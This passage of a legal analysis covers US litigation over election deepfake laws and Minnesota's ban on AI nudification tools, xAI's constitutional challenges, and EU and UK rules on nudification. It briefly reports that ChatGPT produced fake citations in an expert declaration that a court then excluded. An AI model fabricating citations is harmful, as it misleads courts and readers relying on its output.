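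Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state representative who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) holds that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law didn't injure him. His video was labelled as parody, so no reasonable person would believe it and the law didn't cover it. Franson had standing because she shared the video without a label. The court still denied her an injunction because she had voted for the law in May 2023 and did not ask for one until October 2024.

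The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld this decision in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026). To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that she will suffer irreparable harm while the case continues. Chief Judge Colloton reasoned that a plaintiff who waits more than 16 months to seek one undercuts her claim of urgency, even if the harm is to free speech. Franson answered that legislators had amended the law in 2024, but the amendments had not changed the law's definition of a deepfake.

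The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. Kohls and Franson said they had appealed partly for guidance on that question, and Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it doesn't need to give. Their lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), petitioned for a rehearing in March, arguing that precedent lets people sue if a law "arguably" covers what they want to say. Delay also counted against xAI when it tried to block Minnesota's separate ban on nudification tools, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

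Kohls could not pursue his challenge because his parody label protects him from prosecution. Other satirists can cite the ruling if a prosecutor pursues them over a labelled parody. But Minnesota's courts have final authority over the meaning of the state's statutes, and they could interpret this one more broadly.

Minnesota also submitted an expert's declaration that free speech was not enough to counteract deepfakes. The judge excluded it because the expert had used ChatGPT, which generated some fake citations. Her decision about Franson didn't depend on the declaration, but the state will need good evidence that free speech is not enough if a court ever applies strict scrutiny.

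### X Corp.'s own suit

X Corp. brought a separate suit against the Minnesota law under both the First Amendment and Section 230. The court put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit had decided Kohls's appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 the court rejected the Section 230 claim for lack of standing, because the law punishes people who share deepfakes to affect an election and X had not shown that it ever acts with that intent. Judge Laura Provinzino wrote that X "is agnostic about a user's motivation", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

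X won in California and lost in Minnesota because the two laws regulate different parties. AB 2655 imposed duties directly on platforms, so X could easily show an injury. Law professor Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* lists the Minnesota decision among rulings that he thinks give states too much freedom to regulate online speech. X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

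### A fake confession

Suppose that three days before an election, somebody who wants a candidate for mayor to lose posts a realistic AI recording in which she admits taking bribes. The post has no label or comment. The four laws treat this recording and Kohls's video as follows:

| Law | Kohls's video, with "PARODY" in the title | The fake confession |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | After a report, the platform has 72 hours to decide whether the law covers it | The platform must remove it within 72 hours of a report |
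| California AB 2839 | A recipient can sue, because the label is not the one the law prescribes | A recipient can sue |
| Hawaii Act 191 | A crime if a reasonable viewer would believe it, because the label is outside the video | A crime only if it counts as an "advertisement" |
| Minnesota section 609.771 | Lawful | A crime |

Hawaii's law is badly aimed because it covered only communications that identify a candidate and advocate her election or defeat. A deepfake that only shows a candidate confessing arguably doesn't advocate either, but O'Brien's picture of Trump endorsing Green does. Minnesota's law best distinguishes jokes from fraud, which will be its main strength if a court applies strict scrutiny.

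The fake confession is also the best argument for election deepfake laws. If 10,000 people vote and the recording moves 200 of them from the candidate to her opponent, the margin changes by 400 votes. Some people will vote before they hear her denial. Her party may abandon her, or she may withdraw. She might win a libel suit a year later, but that wouldn't make her mayor. However, neither Mendez nor Provinzino cited an election that a fake had decided, so nobody yet knows how large this danger is.

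The First Amendment doesn't protect the person who made the recording, because it is a false statement of fact about a candidate and its maker knew it was false. That meets even the actual malice standard. Mendez accepted that AB 2839 could constitutionally be applied in some cases like this, and a law that let only the defamed candidate sue would be consistent with his suggestions.

The remaining difficulty is that, to help the candidate, a judge would have to order the recording's removal within three days, before a trial had established that it was fake. Judges are especially wary of orders that stop speech in advance, because a corrupt politician could ask for the same order against a genuine recording.

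### xAI and Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at school. It required the developers of these systems and the businesses that use them to disclose information, reduce risks and guard against algorithmic discrimination. KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) explains algorithmic discrimination as biased results that disadvantage people because of traits such as race. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. The company argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026).

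This is the developer-as-editor argument in its broadest form. It has some force if the state makes a company change what its chatbot tells people about race or sex, but much less for a program that scores job applicants. An employer can't defend a discriminatory rejection on the ground that the rejection letter is speech, and in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court explained that a ban on discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. If every duty that affects a model's design burdened its developer's speech, a state could hardly regulate any decision a company handed to a model.

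The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law (PPC Land, *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, 2026). Its complaint relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination by the state. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups. It said this would compel developers to discriminate, while the law permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

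Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes the intervention as consistent with the administration's wider opposition to state regulation of AI. The administration has less reason to endorse xAI's free speech argument, because developers could use it against the administration's own order on "woke AI" if that order were extended beyond the models that federal agencies use.

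A court could accept the equal protection argument without ruling on the free speech question, just as Mendez decided the challenge to AB 2655 under Section 230. Meanwhile, Colorado legislators were trying to amend the law and delay its start. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) still advised employers to prepare for a 30 June start.

### Sexual deepfakes

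The election rulings are weak precedents against laws on sexual deepfakes. Mendez relied on the special protection for speech about public officials, and most fake nudes have nothing to do with public affairs. He also objected to a ban that depended on guesses about electoral prospects, but a ban on fake nudes can be based on what the picture shows.

His milder alternatives would also do little for the person shown in a fake nude. Labeling a candidate's fake confession removes most of the harm because voters then know it isn't real, but labeling a fake nude leaves the humiliation in place, for the same reason that denying it does.

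Some of the reasoning also applies to bans on fake nudes. Such a ban is content-based too, so the state may again have to show that no less restrictive law would work, and broad definitions or open-ended rights to sue would count against the ban. A realistic fake nude that mocks a senator's vanity would again raise the problem of satire. Section 230 would still be an obstacle for states that order platforms to remove users' posts, though it protects a company less when the company's own model made the image.

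The Minnesota decision could also make the TAKE IT DOWN Act harder to enforce, because the crime it creates likewise depends on what a reasonable viewer would take for real. If the word "PARODY" in a title means a realistic video is not a deepfake, someone who posts a fake nude might caption it "AI" and claim the same defence. A court could respond that the Act's test is how the picture looks, regardless of the caption. Legislators still drafting such laws can avoid the problem by stating that a label is no defence.

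## Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools

Most laws on sexual deepfakes penalise the people who make the images (Fortune, 2026), but Minnesota's House File 1606 (HF 1606) penalises whoever provides the AI tool. It covers fake nude images of anyone, unlike the election laws that judges ruled against in California, Hawaii and Montana, which concerned candidates.

### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service to let people nudify images with it, or to nudify an image for them. Nobody may advertise such a service either. An image is "nudified" if it meets two conditions:

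- It shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original, unaltered picture did not show.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The definition of "intimate part" comes from the state's sexual offences statute and covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and "breast of a human being", a phrase that isn't clearly limited to women's breasts.

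The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator must apply substantial skill and judgment to control the result. Someone who retouches a photograph by hand can therefore keep using ordinary editing software. The exemption probably doesn't cover Grok, even for a user who spends an hour refining prompts, because Grok doesn't require that effort.

Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, more than nine times the TAKE IT DOWN Act's penalty per violation. A thousand uses at the maximum would total $500 million, roughly what SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, has set aside for lawsuits. The state must spend the penalties on services for crime victims. The person depicted can also sue the operator for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and legal fees.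 HF 1606 does not make the user who requested the picture liable.

The bill passed 132 to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, had written to legislators supporting the bill and praising its "delicate approach", though it acknowledged that laws restricting AI images raise First Amendment issues. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, later listed the group, along with FIRE, among those concerned about the law's reach.

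### The suit so far

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July, 81 days after Walz signed the law and five days before it took effect. It asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused, and wrote in his *Order* (Frank, 2026) of 31 July that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He cited the trial court's ruling against Mary Franson in *Kohls*.

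Frank heard both sides on 19 August and refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him as finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He thought xAI would have acted sooner if it had feared irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, so his ruling offers little guidance on the First Amendment.

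xAI had also weakened its claim of harm by complying. Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the ruling, and Frank took the changes into account, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. If the company could adjust its product for one state, the state argued, its losses were small and purely financial. The same changes could help the company later if they blocked lawful pictures too. A researcher could have tested this by sending identical harmless requests from Minnesota and from Wisconsin.

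xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted it an injunction for the length of the appeal, in one sentence that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). News reports up to early December 2026 mention no later ruling.

The order is hard to interpret. Earlier in 2026 the same court counted Franson's delay against her, and held in *Maixner v. Eidsness* that even a plaintiff with a good free speech claim must prove such harm separately. Judges considering an injunction during an appeal normally ask how likely the appeal is to succeed, so these judges may have found xAI's constitutional argument promising. They may also have considered an 81-day delay much shorter than Franson's 16 months.

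It is also unclear how much of the law the order suspends. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the ban as blocked, but xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself, so other operators may not be able to rely on the order. Ellison is also the only defendant, and an order against him might not prevent a woman from suing an operator herself.

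### xAI's five objections

xAI argues that HF 1606 covers too much in five ways. The state answered each point in its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

xAI objects that the law covers pictures without any nudity. The state replied that the law is meant to stop AI from showing parts of the body that a person had chosen not to show in that picture. For example, a competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a Speedo, but the law stops AI from putting one on a man who was fully clothed in the picture.

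The state thus accepted that the ban covers some swimwear pictures. It had good reason to want this, since users told Grok to put Ebba Busch in a bikini, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover bikini pictures. But the ban could also stop a shop from letting customers see themselves in its swimsuits, or a family from editing a winter photograph to show themselves in swimwear on a beach.

HF 1606 has no exception for images with political, artistic, journalistic, scientific or medical value. The state said that people may still make such images without automated nudification. For example, it said a satirist could use Photoshop to show a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

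This helps satirists who have the skill or can pay someone who does, but it also exempts skilled abusers. A man who is good at Photoshop can fake a nude of his colleague without making anyone liable under HF 1606, although the state says the injury occurs the moment the image exists. The best defence of the distinction is that few people have the skill and each picture takes them time, while Grok can serve millions of users in seconds.

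Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, objected to the ban's effect on consensual use, telling Frank, "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves." The state answered that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It compared her to a teacher who may not break a DVD's copy protection to show a clip in class, but can use a player with a fast-forward button.

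A camera can't show a woman how she might look after breast reconstruction. The state had a better argument available, which is that an app can't tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed, and an angry ex-husband would falsely tick a box saying his ex-wife had. Legislators could still have let operators defend themselves by proving consent. That would have protected the consenting woman while reducing victims' protection very little.

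The ban imposes strict liability, so an operator breaks the law if a user manages to nudify an image, whatever the operator knew or intended. xAI says this punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce the rule. The state said that xAI could not "play the proverbial ostrich" about what its product does, and pointed to xAI's own figures for 2026, including 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests.

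That is a fair answer to xAI, which knows a great deal, but the law also applies to developers without such knowledge. Suppose an image editor handles 100,000 edits of people's photographs a month in Minnesota and earns 5 cents on each, or $5,000. If 1% of the requests try to undress someone and the filter stops 99% of those, ten get through, and the maximum penalty is $5 million. Even if Ellison sought only 1% of that, the developer would owe $50,000, ten times its revenue for the month. Like the booksellers in *Smith v. California*, it would have an incentive to block lawful material too, in this case by refusing every edit that changes what a person is wearing.

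A developer who publishes an image model for others to download may be in an even worse position, because she can't disable a feature on other people's computers.

xAI says the state has a weaker interest in regulating an image that nobody shares. The state replied that Grok does share the image, with the user who asked for it, and that the injury to dignity happens then. It compared laws against distribution to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

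In January 2026 Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, so making them and publishing them were the same act. The free speech objection is stronger for a picture that stays on one man's phone. The woman in it suffers nothing she is aware of until she learns that it exists, but then she can't know who else has seen it, and nobody can prove to her that he deleted every copy.

### Does xAI have a speech claim at all?

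The state argues more broadly that none of these objections matters, because HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do. It cited *Universal City Studios v. Corley* because the judges upheld an order against a program for decrypting DVDs, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did. Daniel Lyons uses the same case to defend AI output. The state also cited a decision that compared selling decryption tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops.

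If HF 1606 regulates only a function, courts should apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state would have a good chance of winning. The comparison with lock picks is imperfect, because a lock pick works the same way whatever is behind the door, while nobody can tell whether Grok has nudified someone without looking at the picture it produced. The state argues that courts look to a law's purpose, and that the purpose here is to stop the misuse of nudity, not to suppress any idea. Purpose can make a law content-neutral when the harm comes from something other than the message, such as crime around strip clubs, but a fake nude causes harm through what it shows.

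The state also argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, quoting the company's description of Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". That description is good evidence that xAI isn't the author of the images and videos, and it is in tension with the company's claim in its Colorado suit that an AI model is itself protected expression. But it doesn't defeat Barthold's argument that a state can't avoid the First Amendment by regulating the tools people speak with.

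The state argues that xAI cannot raise its users' rights either. A company that challenges a law as overbroad may normally rely on other people's rights, but only if its interests match theirs. xAI bans people who nudify images and has sued some of its users, so the state says the company and those users are opponents.

This argument is persuasive about users who undress strangers, but xAI would be asserting the rights of the satirist or the woman planning surgery. Whether its interests match theirs depends on its policy. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company forbids nude or sexualised images of real people without their consent, so its interests would match those of consenting users. But the state quotes a declaration that describes a flat ban on "nudifying real persons". In Garcia's case, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert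 its users' rights, though that company had no comparable conflict with them.

In its first brief, the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the state accepted that users arguably have speech interests at stake. A Minnesota satirist could therefore bring her own suit. Because HF 1606 doesn't penalise her, she would have to argue that the state had taken away a tool she wanted to use lawfully.

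The state's strongest argument is that xAI has not offered the proof *Moody* requires to challenge an entire law. xAI described colouring pages and candle advertisements, which HF 1606 does not cover. It named a few political pictures that the ban might cover, but did not estimate how many lawful images the ban would block. A court would weigh these examples against tens of thousands of reports about child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment does not protect.

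### A shirtless governor and a reporter

Suppose a satirist uploads an official portrait of a governor in a suit and asks Grok to show him shirtless on a bear. The governor is identifiable, and the portrait did not show his chest. It is uncertain whether a man's chest is an "intimate part." When the state discussed the shirtless strongman, it did not deny that a man's chest counts, and it suggested that the federal court ask Minnesota's Supreme Court what the phrase means.

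Assuming the chest counts, the picture's legality depends on the realism test, which is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the governor. People can know that he never rode a bear and still believe that they are looking at his chest, so the test may not protect all satire, although the state says that it "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody takes a parody as fact. The picture is probably lawful if the satirist gives him a bodybuilder's torso, but it may not be if she gives him a typical body for a man his age. xAI would owe up to $500,000 if it guessed wrong, so it has a strong incentive to refuse both requests.

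Suppose a reporter publishes an investigation, and a man who dislikes it uploads her newspaper photograph to a nudification app. The image is realistic, it shows intimate parts that her blazer covered, and the app requires no skill. The app's operator is liable even if the man never shares the picture. If the reporter proves she lost $8,000 of work and a jury values her distress at $20,000, the jury can award her up to $84,000 before punitive damages. HF 1606 would not let her recover anything from the man, though he might face prosecution under other laws if he published the image.

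The state's defence of satire could hurt the reporter's claim. The operator could label her picture "AI-generated" and argue that nobody would believe the body is hers, much as a caption might put an image outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If Minnesota's courts ignored labels, they would also expose more satire to liability. An exception for matters of public concern, like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provision, would protect satirists better. The reporter could still recover damages, because her naked body has nothing to do with her investigation.

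The reporter would also have to collect the money. Many operators may be abroad or untraceable, so in practice HF 1606 puts the most pressure on large American companies, including those that already prohibit nudification.

### The Justice Department's support for xAI

The Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August but did not ask Frank to grant the injunction. According to Gizmodo, the department argued that federal laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act already address many of the same harms more narrowly, and that a patchwork of state rules could slow the AI industry. It warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

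These are mainly policy arguments. States may generally go further than federal law unless Congress has prevented them, and the Act deals with publishing and removing images, not with the tools that make them. The department's comparison matters if a court applies strict scrutiny, because the state would then have to explain why a law like the federal one would not work. The state argues that xAI's own reports show the images multiplying while those laws were in force. The federal removal duty also depends on someone finding the image first, and the state cited testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made theirs.

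Klasfeld doubts the department's motives. Elon Musk is Trump's biggest donor, and the official who submitted the filing had represented a co-defendant of Trump's. These ties are a reason to read the filing sceptically, but they don't show that its arguments are wrong.

### Laws that require consent or knowledge

Minnesota already had a law on intimate images that had survived strict scrutiny, and Masnick (2026) uses it to criticise the new ban, HF 1606, in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. He despises nudification apps and thinks people should shun those who use them, but he calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and says it lets Musk pose as a First Amendment martyr.

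The older law punishes people who share real private sexual images. In *State v. Casillas* (2020) the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to treat such images as an unprotected category, because the state had not shown a long tradition of banning them. It upheld the law because the legislature had limited it so carefully. The August brief misses this distinction when it cites *Casillas* for the claim that non-consensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected". The two laws differ on most of the features that the court relied on:

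| | The law upheld in *Casillas* | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | Whoever owns or controls the tool |
| Consent | Sharing is a crime only without consent | Consent is no defence |
| State of mind | Intentional sharing, by someone who knew or should have known that the person expected privacy | None required |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medical treatment, commercial images, science, education and matters of public interest | Tools that require skill |

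Masnick reads this list as the conditions a law must meet. The *Casillas* court didn't go quite that far. It upheld the law for several reasons, but it didn't hold that the law would fail if one of them were missing. Some items are also hard to apply to a law aimed at tools. An operator can't know whether a stranger in a photograph expects privacy, so such a law needs some other test of fault.

The most obvious option is to require knowledge. Texas and California have both passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The Texas law appears to make an operator liable only if it knows, or recklessly ignores, that the person depicted has not consented. The August brief quotes one site's slogan, "Undress Any Girl You Want". That site could hardly deny knowledge or recklessness, but the developer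 of a general image editor with a good filter would not be liable.

Such a law is difficult to apply to Grok. xAI knew in January 2026 that users were undressing women in images, but it could say it didn't know whether any particular woman had consented. If general knowledge is enough, the Texas approach comes close to Minnesota's for any company as large as xAI. If the operator must know about the particular image, the law helps a victim only after she has found the image and complained, and by then it may have spread.

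The state relied on the Supreme Court's *Grokster* decision (2005), about software for sharing music and films, to argue that holding the distributor liable may be the only practical remedy when millions of people misuse a product. This reasoning fits nudification well. But the distributors in *Grokster* were liable because they had promoted their software for copying. The case therefore supports a law against operators who encourage nudification better than it supports strict liability.

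A legislature could instead punish the user who makes the image. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill from the same May, would make it a crime to nudify an image of another person. It would not restrict image editors, and it would apply to the man who made the reporter's picture even if he kept it to himself. The law would work only when the police could identify the user, which is sometimes possible. In the case that prompted HF 1606, the victims knew the user.

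### What the women said they had lost

Three women told a House committee in February 2026 that a friend had used their photographs to make pornographic images. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had done the same to more than 80 others. She was afraid to leave her house for weeks, and still looks around restaurants wondering who has seen the pictures. Molly Kelly, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the images were. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt.

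The August brief presents these as injuries to privacy and dignity. It does not argue that the women, or targets in general, are silenced. It comes closest when it describes Asato as a lawmaker who had criticised Musk, but it mentions her only as one of several people suing xAI. Ellison's public statements also concern dignity and emotional and professional harm. The company and the Justice Department had no reason to raise the effect on targets' speech.

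The omission makes sense as a legal strategy. xAI conceded that the state had a compelling interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, so the state had little to gain from naming a second interest. The argument could also have hurt the state's case. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign spending, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. The state could answer that a ban on fake nudes doesn't limit how much anyone may say against a reporter. But it would need evidence that people in public life speak more when these tools are unavailable, and nobody in the case has offered any.

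## How European law weighs the two interests

When Minnesota defended its ban, it did not argue that fake nudes silence the people in them, and American law gave it little reason to. In Europe, a speaker attacked by private individuals may have a claim against the state under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including the UK and every EU member. People who have failed in their national courts can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

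### The three-part test

The first paragraph of Article 10 gives everyone freedom of expression. The second lets governments restrict that freedom because using it "carries with it duties and responsibilities", a phrase with no equivalent in the First Amendment. A restriction has to meet three conditions:

1. It is prescribed by law, and the law is clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids.
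2. It pursues one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as preventing crime or protecting "the reputation or rights of others".
3. It is necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it answers a pressing social need and restricts speech no more than that need justifies.

Most cases are decided on the third condition, where judges assess proportionality. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court held that Article 10 protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but upheld Britain's seizure of a sex education book for schoolchildren. It reasoned that national authorities have some leeway, called the margin of appreciation, to judge what their own society needs. The Court allows much less leeway when a government restricts political speech.

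European judges seldom exclude speech from protection at the start, the way American judges do with unprotected categories. A man who makes a fake nude of a woman can invoke Article 10, but he will probably lose when the judges weigh his interest against hers.

### The letter to Khadija Ismayilova

Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist in Baku, reported on the business interests of the Azerbaijani president's family. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Khadija Ismayilova v. Azerbaijan* (2019), she received a letter on 7 March 2012 with six stills from a camera hidden in her bedroom. The stills showed her having sex with her boyfriend, and the letter warned that she would be "shamed" unless she stopped what she was doing. She went public the same day and said nobody would silence her. A week later somebody posted the video online. In April 2013 another sex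 video appeared, this time with a woman meant to resemble her, similar to a deepfake but made without AI.

Ismayilova found more cameras in her flat and a phone line installed to transmit the footage. By her account, a telephone engineer admitted in front of an investigator that he had laid the line on his supervisor's instructions, and the investigator later tore up his record of the meeting. Prosecutors published a progress report that gave her address and named her boyfriend, friends and colleagues.

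The Court applied the three-part test to the progress report because Article 8, which protects private life, has the same structure as Article 10. The government said it wanted to inform the public and counter a "negative opinion" of the investigators. The judges answered that the government could have described the investigation without the private details, so publishing them was unnecessary.

The claims about the cameras and videos were harder to decide because Ismayilova could not prove that state agents were responsible. The judges therefore relied on the state's positive obligation, its duty to protect people's rights from violations by private individuals. They held that Article 10 requires a state to create "a favourable environment for participation in public debate" in which people can speak without fear. The attacks appeared to be connected with her journalism, so Azerbaijan had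 to protect her freedom of expression as well as her privacy. Its flawed investigation breached both duties. The Court awarded her €15,000.

She kept writing, publishing two articles on the president's family in May 2012 and more after that, and the Court did not require her to show that she had written less. A target of abuse who relies on this judgment can therefore avoid the weakest part of the silencing argument, which is the shortage of proof that abuse reduces speech. But the target still needs a plausible link between the attack and her work. The Court also relied on reports that people who attacked journalists in Azerbaijan were rarely brought to justice, and a journalist in Denmark would struggle to find similar evidence.

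The judgment also concerned a failure to investigate something that was already a crime. It does not require states to ban hidden cameras, so it is hard to read it as requiring them to ban image generators. A government that chose to ban image generators could still cite the judgment to explain why.

In a later case, the Court found that Azerbaijan had also failed to protect Ismayilova's private life and reputation when its courts dismissed her complaints against newspapers that publicised the tape, according to OC Media's *ECHR rules in favour of journalist Khadija Ismayilova over sex-tape articles*.

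### Why American law has no counterpart

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his small son. They left the boy with his father, who beat him and caused permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits what the state may do to people and does not generally oblige it to protect them from one another. A journalist who sued because the police had ignored the men sending her fake nudes would probably lose for the same reason.

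The closest American rule restrains police officers from silencing a speaker because a hostile crowd threatens her, and only the officers can violate it. Congress and the states may protect targets, as Congress did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but a target cannot sue to make them do so. She can claim protection for her speech as her own right at the European Court of Human Rights, whereas in an American court her speech can only be one of the government's reasons for a law.

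### The EU's ban

The EU is separate from the Strasbourg court and has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression in nearly the same words as Article 10. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added a ban on nudification systems to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban binds providers, the companies that put an AI system on the EU market or into service. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes providers based outside the EU. The ban also binds deployers who use a system to make the forbidden material. But the AI Act does not count someone as a deployer for personal, non-professional use, so a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a colleague is probably outside the ban and left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states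 until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce and publish sexually explicit fakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Intimate parts are chiefly the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The definition excludes the inner thighs and male chests that cause problems in Minnesota. The ban also excludes bikini pictures, so it would not have stopped Grok from generating an image of Ebba Busch in a bikini.

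The ban applies only if the person's body looks credible, but the scene around it can be implausible. It would therefore cover a depiction of a naked governor on a bear if the governor's body looked real. It does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

European law allows a generated intimate image of a real person if that person's consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A woman planning breast reconstruction can use an app to see the likely result, which Minnesota's law seems to forbid. An app built to produce such images must have a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

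The law is less strict on general-purpose image models. A provider whose system isn't meant for nudification breaks the law only if users can reproducibly get such pictures out of it without significant technical modification, the provider could reasonably have foreseen this, and its safeguards are inadequate. The regulation's preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

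The developer in the Minnesota example, whose filter lets ten abusive pictures through in a month, could owe up to $5 million there. In the EU she would owe nothing, as long as her filter was as good as others could make it and she corrected the failures she learned about. If she released her model for anyone to download, regulators would have to consider that when deciding which corrections were reasonable.

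Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €1.4 billion for an inadequate filter. The rule protects start-ups from large fines, but the businesses most focused on making fake nude images of strangers also face the smallest fines, so an order to leave the market would hurt them more.

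National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems embedded in the largest platforms. Grok on X seems to fit both descriptions. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

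### British law

The UK left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not apply there. The Convention still does, and British judges apply Article 10 directly under the Human Rights Act 1998. Parliament has concentrated on what users do with AI output. In England and Wales, for example, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent has been a specific crime since January 2024, whether the image is real or fake.

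The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two offences, in force since February 2026, that do not require an image to be shared. The first is intentionally creating a realistic fake intimate image of an adult who has not consented. The second is asking somebody to create one, even if the image is never made. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant wanted to distress the person depicted or to get sexual gratification. Defendants have a defence if they reasonably believed that the person consented, or if they can prove a reasonable excuse, which is the defence a satirist would have to use. Pictures of people in underwear count as intimate images, so the British definition is broader than the EU's.

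These offences came too late to cover the people who told Grok to strip women in January 2026. They would cover most people who did the same now, because typing the instruction is itself the crime, but finding those people is difficult. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also use its Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. Jess Asato's suit against xAI relies instead on privacy and data protection law.

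Britain, like the United States, now requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law sets no fixed deadline. They want the EU to adopt another British idea, "failure to prevent" liability, which holds a company responsible for other people's wrongdoing unless it took proper precautions. Britain already applies it to bribery. They would also give app stores, payment companies and web hosts new duties, which could affect a foreign site that ignores fines.

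### A minister and a reporter

Suppose two people in an EU country use the same image editor. One is a satirist who wants a photorealistic picture of the finance minister naked at a lectern, like the emperor without clothes, because the minister has been telling voters that the budget is in good shape. The other is a man who wants a naked picture of the reporter who exposed misconduct at his business. The editor has few safeguards and makes both pictures. The regulator fines the developer under a ban, and the developer argues in court that the ban violates freedom of expression.

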